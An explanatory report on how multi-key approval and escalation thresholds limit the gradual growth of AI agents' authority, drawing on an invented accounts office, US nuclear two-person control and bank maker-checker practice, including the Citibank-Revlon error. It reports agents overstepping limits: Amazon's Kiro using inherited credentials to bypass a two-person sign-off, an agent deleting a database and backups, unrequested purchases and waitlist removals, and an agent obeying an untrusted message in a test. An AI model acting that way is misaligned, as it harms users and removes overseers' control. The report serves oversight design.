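# Multi-key approval and escalation thresholds as limits on the growth of automated authority

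## What automated authority is and how it grows in small steps

Automated authority is what a system may do without a person deciding, including which actions it may take, which resources it may use and in what amounts. A heating controller has a little of it. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, can have a great deal. A single agent may have access to an office's email, files and bank accounts, and whoever runs it can widen that access by changing a setting. Such authority often grows through many small grants. Institutions try to keep the growth deliberate by requiring several people to approve a step before it takes effect, and by setting thresholds beyond which a person must decide. Both practices predate AI. Armed forces apply the two-person rule to nuclear weapons, and banks have one employee enter a payment and another release it.

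### An invented accounts office

In an invented example, a city government's accounts office pays about 60 supplier invoices each working day. In January the office sets up an AI agent to draft payments, and a clerk checks and releases each one. The drafts are good, and in March the finance director and the city treasurer sign a one-page description that lets the agent pay invoices under $1,000 by itself, from the operating account, to suppliers already on the payee list. The payments manager, who can edit the agent's settings without anyone else's approval, makes three more changes before the year ends.

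| Month (invented case) | Change | Reason | What the agent can now do without a person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Drafts payments | Clerks spend hours typing | Nothing that moves money |
| March | Pays invoices under $1,000 | Clerks rarely correct the small drafts | Pay known suppliers from one account |
| June | Limit rises to $5,000 | Suppliers complain of late payment | Pay the same suppliers larger sums |
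| September | Gains a second bank account | The grants account has a backlog | Pay known suppliers from either account |
| November | May add payees | New suppliers wait a week for set-up | Create a payee and pay it, from either account |

A sensible manager might have made any one of these changes, but nobody in the office ever decided whether one program should be able to both add a supplier and pay it. At 60 payments a day, the most the program could pay out without a person's approval was nothing in January, just under $60,000 a day in March and just under $300,000 a day from June. The November change didn't raise the limit, but it probably mattered more than the June one, because until then a false invoice had to name a supplier that a person had put on the list.

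Armesto and Kolb (2026) state in *Toward a Science of Intent* that permission for each step does not amount to permission for the whole sequence. For example, an institution may let someone draft a payment instruction and let the same person approve payments, but forbid that person to do both in one workflow.

### Approving an action and approving a scope

Authority is easy to confuse with ability. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (what actions its software makes possible) and its authority (what effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise treats permissions as separate from the capabilities and access a system already has. The distinction matters because agents improve. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization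 for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the rule that an agent cannot enlarge its declared authority merely by learning or discovering a new capability. In the invented office, someone might cite the agent's growing skill at reading invoices as a reason to raise its limit, but the skill does not itself raise the limit.

The authorised baseline is the last full description of a system's authority that the responsible people reviewed and approved. Here, it is the page that the director and treasurer signed in March. By November, the agent's payment limit, accounts and power over the payee list all differ from what that page describes.

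A clerk who releases one drafted payment gives an action approval, which permits only that act. By raising the limit to $5,000, the manager gives a scope approval, which changes what the system may do from then on. A scope approval creates a standing permission, which applies to later actions without a new decision. Standing permissions are ordinary and useful. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every act. In their example, a travel agent program may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work and keep case-by-case grants, with human approval where appropriate, for high-stakes domains.

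The $200 in the travel example is an escalation threshold, a stated condition that moves a decision from the system to one or more people. A threshold can also be something other than a sum of money, such as "any new payee."

Multi-key authorisation is a rule that an action or grant takes effect only when a set number of separate people approve it. Each person whose approval counts is called a key-holder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the two-person form in its glossary entry for *dual authorization*. This form requires "the presence and actions of at least two authorized persons", each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures.

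An office that checks payments carefully still needs to limit who can change the scope of those checks. Suppose an office requires two diligent clerks to approve every payment of $5,000 or more, and the payments manager, acting alone, raises that threshold to $50,000. The clerks still check every payment they receive, but a $20,000 payment no longer needs their approval. The same problem exists even if two people must approve every payment, whatever its size, because anyone who can switch off that rule alone has more power over payments than any of the people who approve them.

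The remedy is to require multi-key approval for changes to the rules themselves. IBM's *Dual authorization* describes a product in which a configuration change takes effect only after a second administrator approves it, and switching off that requirement also needs a second administrator. Tomašev and colleagues use the term meta-permissions for limits on which permissions a party may grant to others. An agent with access to its own settings is a special case of the lone manager. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, advises developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

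### Five routes of growth

In the invented office, authority grows when people grant it, which leaves a trail of changed settings, but it can also grow in ways that leave less of a trail. Much of the evidence comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 44 of them, permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose spread into broader activities. In 261, the agent went beyond what the user understood the current task to include. These counts cover only what reached the press and two incident databases, so they don't measure how often either happens in use.

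The most obvious way automated authority grows is that people see a system work and deliberately give it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on research by the AI company Anthropic, describes this among users of the coding agent Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom.

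An agent can also inherit credentials, the keys and tokens that tell a computer system what their holder may do. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, that access let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another of their cases, a token issued for managing internet domains also carried a hidden permission to delete live data, and a coding agent used it to delete a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises against letting agents use the credentials of the people they serve, and recommends giving each agent a specified set of permissions.

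Automated authority can also grow when temporary permissions outlast their purpose. Microsoft's Copilot went on returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep, in which a capability remains usable after the last step that justified it. For example, an agent might read a file, change a configuration and then send a message. If it gains a permission for each step and gives none back, it holds all three at the last step, when it needs only one. *CreepScope* reports a test of a similar sequence in a simulated mail task, where an untrusted message asked the agent to send a second email after the approved one. The agent sent it in all nine runs in which the permission stayed live, and in none of the three in which each permission expired with its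 step. The test was small, and the expiry relied on knowing in advance exactly what every step would need, which people in a real office don't know.

Ordinary approvals can turn into lasting rules in much the same way. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. They found that after one task, the agent could run 12% of the actions that normally require approval without asking, and that this share rose to 84% after 64 tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them when circumstances change or make them expire over time.

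Automated authority is what a system may do without a person deciding, so it grows when reviewers stop reviewing, even if the system's settings stay the same. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading has handed the decision to the system. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests, makes this likely in any busy office. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On a fatal trip, the system was active for 37 minutes, and the driver, who was still formally supervising it, had hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

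Lastly, a system may act beyond its instructions. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In a case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised in August, an agent booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. Both agents already had the access they needed, without their users widening it, and only their instructions limited how they used it.

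### What thresholds and keys can do

Suppose the invented office had also adopted a rule in March that any change to the agent's limit, accounts or payee rights must go to the finance director and the treasurer, and takes effect only if both agree. The June, September and November changes would all have met this threshold for escalation. The two-key requirement would have stopped the payments manager from making any of them alone, though the director and treasurer might still have agreed to all three.

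Neither safeguard tests whether a step is wise. Armesto and Kolb note that "authorized" means authorised under an explicit policy, which may be a poor one. The judgement has to come from the key-holders, which is why the NIST definition requires people who can detect a wrong procedure, not just a certain number of people. They also need requests they can understand, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an approval the approver cannot understand does not count as one. Two people might sign a request to "enable payee write access" when they would have refused to "let the agent create suppliers and pay them".

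A narrower weakness of thresholds is that they respond only to what they measure. Adding a second bank account does not trigger a $5,000 payment threshold. Neither do three $4,900 invoices from the same supplier on the same day, though they total $14,700.

A rule about scope changes applies only when somebody makes one. It covers deliberate grants well but may miss an inherited credential, because nobody files a request to widen the agent's powers when an engineer assigns it a bug. A permission that should have lapsed involves no step at all, so the remedy is an end date. Key-holders can also satisfy the rule without paying attention to what they approve. For an agent that exceeds its instructions, the useful protection is a technical limit on what its access allows, with a threshold that applies when it acts. Even that can fail, as it did with Kiro, where a two-person rule was in place and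 the agent got past it with an engineer's permissions.

### Malice, error and drift

Unwanted growth in authority can come from someone who intends harm, from someone who makes a mistake, or from a series of individually acceptable steps whose combined effect nobody checks. These sources call for different designs, and a safeguard that works well against one can be nearly useless against another. Zhang and Zhang similarly divide changes in the agent itself into those that are adversarial, those that are benign, and those that are an unintended result of optimising for success at the task.

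In the invented office, a malicious payments manager might add a shell company as a supplier and have the agent pay it $4,900 at a time. Guarding against this requires key-holders who are hard to recruit or impersonate. They need separate credentials and preferably different bosses. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of a control from NIST's security catalogue, presents two-person approval as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

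An agent might mistakenly read an invoice for $412.00 as $4,120. Nobody is hiding anything in this case, so the second key-holder's independence from the first matters less than knowing the work and seeing the original invoice. A close colleague who has dealt with the same suppliers for years may be the best person to catch this error but a poor choice for catching fraud by a friend.

The table shows a gradual drift in the agent's authority, and extra keys do little to prevent it. Two honest and competent people could have approved the June, September and November changes one by one, for the same reasons the manager had. Reid and colleagues describe a related difficulty in systems of several agents, where harm can emerge from many individually reasonable actions and investigators find no decisive step to blame. It helps to show the key-holders the March page beside a list of everything the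 agent can do now. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar proposal, that organisations write permission rules as code so that they can check the combined effect of many grants before deployment.

The kinds also reinforce one another. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access, and alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. Requiring a second key-holder to approve each payment would have made it harder for the attacker to make payments, and regularly checking the agent's access against what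 its job required would have reduced the access the attacker inherited.

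## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US armed forces do not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon. The Air Force calls this rule the two-person concept, and it is probably the best-known example of multi-key authorisation. It is easily confused with the coded locks on some weapons and with the President's authority to order their use. The distinction matters to anyone borrowing from nuclear practice, because the two-person concept governs how staff handle a weapon and does not limit who may order its use.

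### How the two-person concept works

"Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of its official doctrine, requires more than NIST's general definition of dual authorisation. At least two people must be present throughout nuclear operations, and each must be certified by a reliability screening programme and know the task and its safety and security rules. A trustworthy guard who had not learned to service warheads could not be the second person for a technician servicing one, because the guard would not recognise a mistake.

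The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets detailed, binding rules for its units. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical part of one. Someone who does not qualify for a two-person team may enter only with an escort of two people who do. The person controlling entry cannot count as one of the pair inside, and two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair. Staff must score at least 80% on a closed-book test before starting work, and they repeat the training every 15 months. A team member who sees a wrong procedure must step in immediately to stop it.

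The instruction also excludes some people because of what they know. Sigma 14 is a category of secret information about weaknesses in nuclear weapons, including ways to bypass their protections. No one with access to it may join a team that could reach a weapon. Such an expert might be very good at spotting sabotage, but could presumably also commit it without being noticed by a partner who knew less.

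Locks and distance reinforce the rule in some places. A storage area for critical components may have two padlocks, with no one person able to open both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes missile launch controls with two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

Under the Air Force instruction, it is a violation for a lone person in a no-lone zone to have had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if they did not, and staff must report it. Losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if that colleague could not have reached anything important, for example while using a lavatory inside the zone. Staff may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but they must report doing so. A war exercise does not count as an emergency.

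The Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it once did. The 2013 version, which Wellerstein quotes, was meant "to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform" a wrong act. The current version is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, since one of the two people may be tired, distracted or complicit.

### Coded locks and the President's authority

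A permissive action link is a lock on the weapon itself. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, defines it as a device that blocks arming or launch until someone enters a set code. The two-person concept depends on people watching each other, so it protects a weapon only while both are present and alert. A lock works without anyone watching and still obstructs a thief who has overpowered the guards, but it does not stop a technician from damaging a weapon during maintenance, which a second person might notice.

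Launch crews face a similar barrier. According to the Department of Defense handbook, crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need a code from outside before they can use their weapons, and they receive it only after the President has authorised an attack. Even if the two officers in a missile crew agree to launch, they cannot do so without that code.

Neither safeguard limits the President. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the current policy, describes the President as "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". Commanders may not use a weapon until they have an authentic order, but the President can give that order without a second person's consent. The invented accounts office would have the same arrangement if every large payment needed two clerks to release it, and the clerks had to release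 any payment the finance director ordered. They could stop a forged order or a mistyped amount, but not a foolish decision by the director. US nuclear practice is therefore a precedent only for requiring two people to carry out a decision that one person can make alone.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict because an extra safeguard may give a weapon another way to fail in war, while anything that makes the weapon quicker to use may leave more room for accident or misuse. Air Force doctrine calls a version of this conflict the "usability paradox". An enemy must believe that the United States could use its weapons quickly, but the weapons must not be so usable that one person or a mechanical fault could set one off.

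The Department of Defense handbook sets numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. The chance that a weapon detonates prematurely in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Engineers can test parts against these limits. The chance that a disturbed officer or an ally's pilot will use a weapon without orders is much harder to estimate, and that second danger led to coded locks.

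### Weapons on allied aircraft

Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe for its allies to use in a war. US law required the weapons to stay in American custody until hostilities began. A group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, inspected more than fifteen sites in eight countries. In a letter to President Kennedy in February 1961, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, warned that the weapons could be used without authorisation under a custody system he called "fictional".

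Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with the group. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts Agnew's memory of an airbase where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear weapons, with German pilots in virtual control of them. Agnew asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without authorisation. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, describes Agnew telling the story at a conference, with an 18-year-old sentry and a pilot already in the cockpit, but leaves open whether this was in Germany or Turkey. Agnew was speaking decades later, so the details are uncertain. Holifield's letter, written within months of the trip, supports the main point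 that American custody of those aircraft's weapons depended on one sentry, who could enforce it only by damaging them.

Kennedy wondered whether US control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He halted further shipments to allies until plans for locks were in progress. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use it. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four things that a lock might do:

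- stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures partly met the first aim. No available lock could fully meet the last aim, which required a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, with installation due to finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the programme top priority.

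Military leaders had resisted the devices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Engineers had called the devices "prescribed action links" before someone chose "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had recommended electronic devices after its inspection, worried about deciding to install them in all weapon systems before anyone had experience operating them.

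Wiesner responded to the worry that the locks would reduce readiness. He argued that the equipment was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that a headquarters that could send an order to fire could send a code by the same route. If necessary, officials could also release the code to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks.

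This last answer is a large concession because, as Wiesner acknowledged, it would also restore the earlier level of control. According to the memorandum, commanders at any level could hold the codes. If the code is kept at a distant headquarters, someone there must agree before the lock can be opened, but if the custodian carries it, the lock mainly slows down people who have not yet stolen the code or persuaded the custodian to give it to them.

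### Launch codes and orders given in advance

Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe but not the Minuteman, a long-range missile that two-officer crews control from launch centres in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr in 2014 that these missiles had no locking codes until 1977. Ten years earlier, Blair had made the more specific claim that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set the codes to zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. He recalled a checklist that required crews to confirm that the panel still showed only zeros. The Air Force denied this in 2014, telling Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

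The dispute is between a launch officer's memory and an institution's denial, and outsiders cannot easily settle it. The two versions of Blair's claim differ on whether there was a lock at all, but the consequence is the same, because a code that everyone in the crew knows does not stop any of them.

Blair also described how two Minuteman crew members could have defeated two-person control by composing a complete and valid launch order. That order could then have gone out to the entire strategic missile force, not just their own missiles. A two-person rule offers no protection against two people who agree with each other. Burr quotes Blair's overall judgement that for many decades control of the most destructive weapons leaned "much more strongly toward always".

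The same preference led to advance delegation. A surprise attack might kill the President or cut communications before anyone could order a response. In 1959 President Eisenhower issued instructions letting certain commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if there was no time to get a presidential decision. Burr mentions these instructions only in a note, but adds Blair's statement that extensive delegation of this kind lasted throughout the Cold War.

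In this report's terms, Eisenhower gave commanders a standing permission through a scope approval. He decided once, in general terms, and left commanders to judge later whether the conditions held. Two-person control in the launch crews would not have limited this delegated authority, because a crew checks whether an order is genuine, and an order given under that authority would presumably have looked genuine.

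### Six warheads leave Minot

In August 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The warheads were inside cruise missiles under the wing of a B-52 bomber, and staff believed the missiles carried dummy warheads. The people who took the missiles out of storage, moved them to the aircraft and prepared the flight all had checks to make, but none found the nuclear warheads. Staff at Barksdale found them about a day and a half later.

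Staff follow nuclear handling rules only when they believe a weapon is nuclear, a weakness that has little to do with the number of checkers. At Minot, once staff had taken the missiles for ordinary ones, they no longer gave them the guards and paperwork that a nuclear weapon requires. The later checks were also less independent than they looked, because a person who expects a dummy and knows that colleagues have already handled the missile has little reason to look hard.

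The Air Force responded by rewriting its rules for maintaining nuclear weapons. The new edition, dated January 2008, replaced one that was eight months old. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it made the same person responsible for accounting for munitions and acting as weapons custodian. It also stopped bases from storing nuclear and non-nuclear munitions together. The first change made it clearer who was responsible and the second made the original mistake harder to commit, but neither added another signature.

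### How far the analogy holds for automated systems

Nuclear operations are rare enough for two trained people to give each one their full attention. In the invented accounts office, the agent pays 60 invoices a day. If two clerks each spent three minutes on every invoice, they would use six hours of working time a day, and the office would have little reason to keep the agent. The agent's scope changed only four times in the year, so two people could have spent a whole morning on each change and used only four mornings each. Nuclear-style scrutiny therefore suits scope approvals, and perhaps a few very large payments, much better than routine payments.

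Nuclear weapons are also physical objects kept in guarded places, and a second person in a no-lone zone can see what a technician touches. By contrast, anyone with the right password can change an agent's payment limit from a laptop at home without passing a guard, and nobody sees the change unless the software notifies someone. Even a second clerk sitting beside the payments manager would see only what the screen displayed.

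The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* explains that newer weapon systems rely increasingly on digital technology, and quotes a senior official as saying that the four basic standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The fourth standard in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) called only for "adequate security". The 2024 version covers unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means", but the change does not take effect until the department and the armed services have issued detailed rules. Nuclear practice therefore offers long experience with fences, seals and two-person control, but less with software permissions.

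A third difference is that a warhead stays inert until someone acts on it, so the two-person concept only has to guard against people. (Autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves, go through a separate approval process.) An AI agent acts without a person at the controls and may use a person's credentials, as Amazon's Kiro did when it bypassed a two-person sign-off. In software, a two-person rule may therefore need to stop agents as well as people from acting alone.

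Some nuclear rules carry over despite these differences. One is to keep the means of approval outside the thing that needs approval. Modern warheads contain switches that stay open until they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses. One of these patterns signals human intent, and according to the handbook it cannot be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to keep the key-holders' passwords and approval tokens off every system the agent can reach. Another lesson, from the history of the NATO locks, is that the key-holder should not be someone who can be expected to hand over the code whenever work is urgent.

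The rule about opportunity also applies to the invented office. Suppose a software fault lets the payments manager change the agent's settings alone for one week. An auditor who looks only for improper changes may find none and end the audit. Under the nuclear rule, the manager's ability to change the settings alone would itself be a reportable violation, and the office would look for the fault before anyone used it.

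The U.S. Air Force's handling of "deviations", which are approved departures from nuclear safety requirements, may be the most useful lesson for controlling the gradual growth of automated authority. The Air Force instruction limits temporary deviations to 12 months and requires measures to offset the added risk. Commands must review permanent deviations every year. Each request must list any other existing or pending deviations on the same system or requirement, because deviations that seem harmless alone may create a weakness together. Safety staff assess the combined effect of all deviations once a year and report to the head of the Air Force.

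The instruction also sets escalation thresholds. Staff rate a nuclear risk by its probability and severity. A major command can accept risks rated up to "high", but those rated "very high", "extreme" or "existential" must go through a specialist group to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A local commander therefore cannot accept the most serious risks alone, however strong the operational reasons seem.

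The instruction sets these requirements, but it is not evidence that units follow them well. The requirements would still suit the invented office, where each change to the agent's authority departed from the page the director and treasurer signed in March. The June increase to $5,000 would have expired after a year unless someone justified it again. The September request would have listed the June increase, and the November request would have listed both. Before deciding whether the agent could add payees, the director and treasurer would have read that it could already pay up to $5,000 at a time from either of two accounts.

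## Dual control of payments in banking

Banks use two-person approval for everyday office work, on a scale that nuclear forces never need. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* reports that banks wire an estimated $5.4 trillion each day. Banking is therefore a closer model for the invented accounts office than a missile base. In one well-documented banking failure, three people approved a payment that none of them meant to make.

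### Entering, checking and approving a payment

Bankers call the usual procedure maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters the payee, account number, amount and date, and the software holds the payment as pending. A second employee, the checker, compares the entry with the invoice or the customer's instruction and either passes it or sends it back. If the checker corrects the amount, a well-designed system requires somebody else to check it, because the checker has now acted as a maker. Larger payments also go to an approver, who is usually more senior. The software releases the money only after the last required approval.

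The sum at which the approver joins is an escalation threshold. If the invented office set it at $50,000, a $3,000 invoice for printer paper would need two people and an $80,000 roof repair would need three. In January, the agent was the maker and a clerk was the checker. When the office set its $1,000 limit in March, it also removed the checker for invoices below that amount.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits in US banks and examines many of them. Its examiners use the guide *Wire Transfers* (2024) to check whether different people set access rights, enter payments and approve them. Anyone who can create user accounts could create a second identity and approve their own payment, so examiners look for people who can send wires under more than one set of credentials. They also look for former employees who still have access, and check that the dollar limits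 in the software match the bank's policy or what its board approved.

The guide also covers restrictions largely unrelated to the number of approvers. A bank may limit the hours when staff can enter payments or the countries that can receive them, and it may require a special procedure for new payees. A new-payee procedure would have applied to the invented office's November change, which let the agent create a payee and pay it. The guide is evidence of what supervisors look for, not of how well banks comply, and examiners are meant to use only the procedures relevant to each bank.

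After the money has gone, a reconciler compares the payments that the bank meant to make with the movements in its accounts. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises US credit unions. Its *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017) gives the initiator, approver and reconciler as an example of roles that a large credit union should assign to different employees. A small credit union with very few staff may ask a board member to approve wires instead. The invented office could similarly ask the treasurer to act as checker when only one clerk is at work.

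### Separation of duties, dual control and split knowledge

Maker-checker is one form of separation of duties. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, defines this in its *PCI SSC Glossary* as dividing the steps of a function among several people so that no individual can subvert it. According to the FDIC's manual *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), one person's work serves as proof that another's is accurate. It can do so only if the two people could have reached different results. The manual adds that the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably" when two or more people take part, though it gives no figures.

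Dual control protects something sensitive by requiring two or more people to act together to use it. They do the same job jointly, as a missile crew does when it turns its keys, whereas separation of duties gives the maker and checker different jobs, often done at different times.

Split knowledge applies the same idea to a secret. NIST's *split knowledge* gives two definitions. The looser one requires only that no individual or team knows the whole secret. The stricter one, for cryptographic keys, requires that each part on its own reveal nothing about the original key.

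Suppose the secret is the four-digit code 4719. If one person holds 47 and another holds 19, neither knows the whole code, which satisfies the looser definition. But each has only 100 possibilities to try instead of 10,000. To meet the stricter definition, a computer could pick a random number, say 8256, for the first person and give the second person 6563. Adding the two numbers digit by digit and dropping any tens produces 4719 (8 plus 6 is 14, which leaves 4). Either number alone is consistent with every possible code, so its holder still has 10,000 possibilities to try.

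NIST's stricter definition also requires the holders to enter their parts separately into a cryptographic device, which combines them. If they read the parts aloud to each other, each would know the whole secret and could act alone. The invented office could use split knowledge for the password that controls the agent's settings, which would stop the payments manager from changing them without help but would not guard against a wrong amount on an invoice.

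### How Citibank paid off Revlon's loan by mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics firm Revlon, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman tried the resulting lawsuit. *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, repeats his findings of fact nearly word for word.

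Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon took out in 2016, which meant that it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020, a few lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon chose to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day. It did not intend to repay the principal, which was not due for another three years.

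In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest and perhaps only way to carry out the exchange was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan without the departing lenders. The bank therefore relied on a few settings to stop an $894 million payment that its staff had just entered.

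Flexcube sent money out by wire by default because most of its payments went to outside parties. To override this, staff had to set three fields to the wash account, according to Citibank's manual.

| Flexcube field | What the manual required | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Set to the wash account | Set it to the wash account |
| FRONT | Set to the wash account | Left it unset |
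| FUND | Set to the wash account | Left it unset |

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required three people to review a transaction. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank's business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the principal in the bank, an understandable mistake given the field's name.

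The maker finished at 5:45 p.m. and emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed the transaction, agreed, and told the approver the same thing. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

As the checker completed the last steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give the amount or show whether the money was interest, principal or both. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank and clicked "yes". A correct transaction would presumably have produced the same warning, since it also sent out interest, so the checker could not use the warning to tell a correct payment from a mistaken one. A message that about $902 million was leaving the bank would have been much harder to square with a $7.8 million interest payment.

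The warning was a soft block, which the user can override. A Citigroup trader also overrode one before a costly error in 2022. Replacing the warning with a hard block, which the user cannot override, would not have been a sensible fix on its own because it would also have stopped the intended interest payment.

Staff kept their shared belief despite plain evidence against it. An hour after the release, the maker sent the checker screenshots for the file that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account, and so saw nothing wrong. The next morning, when the loss came to light, the approver warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". The approver learned only later that day that Flexcube had followed the settings staff had given it.

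### Why the third reviewer did not help

The three reviewers had little chance of correcting one another because they all misunderstood the software in the same way. A fourth colleague with the same misunderstanding would probably have approved the payment as well. Multiplying three small error rates would therefore give a misleading estimate of the protection. Some payment systems make the checker retype the amount without seeing the maker's entry, which is a good way to catch a mistyped digit. It would not have helped here because the checker would have set the same single field.

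A reviewer could have found the mistake without knowing anything about the three fields. Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest. At about 5:30 p.m., before the wires went out, Citibank had sent the lenders notices that listed the interest due but no principal. The total leaving the bank exceeded the amount in either record by about $894 million. A person or a simple program could have compared the figures before release if Flexcube could show the total.

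The invented office has the same weakness if its clerks rely on the agent's summaries. If the agent misreads $412.00 as $4,120, its summary repeats the error, and two clerks who read nothing else will both approve the wrong sum. An agent that reviews another agent's work could also miss the error if both run on the same AI model and both misread the decimal point.

### Recovering the money

Citibank discovered the error about fifteen hours after the payment, during a routine reconciliation of the previous day's credits and debits. The checker began the reconciliation at about 9 a.m. and quickly found that the principal had been paid out. Citibank started sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for roughly 200 lenders returned about $385 million.

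Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it, because the mistake had repaid the lenders in full when Revlon was in financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank sued within a week, and the trial court promptly barred the managers from disposing of the money during the case.

In February 2021, Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Under a New York rule called discharge for value, a creditor may sometimes keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the debt was not yet due and there were enough warning signs that a prudent recipient would have asked questions. For example, the loan agreement entitled lenders to advance notice of an early repayment, and they had received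 none. The appeals court still accepted Furman's account of how Citibank came to send the money.

The dispute ended that December, when Citibank reached an agreement with all ten managers. According to Insurance Journal (2022), lawyers for both sides told the court that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned by then. Recovery had taken more than two years, even though Citibank knew who had the money and a court had ordered them not to dispose of it.

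### A trader who controlled both sides

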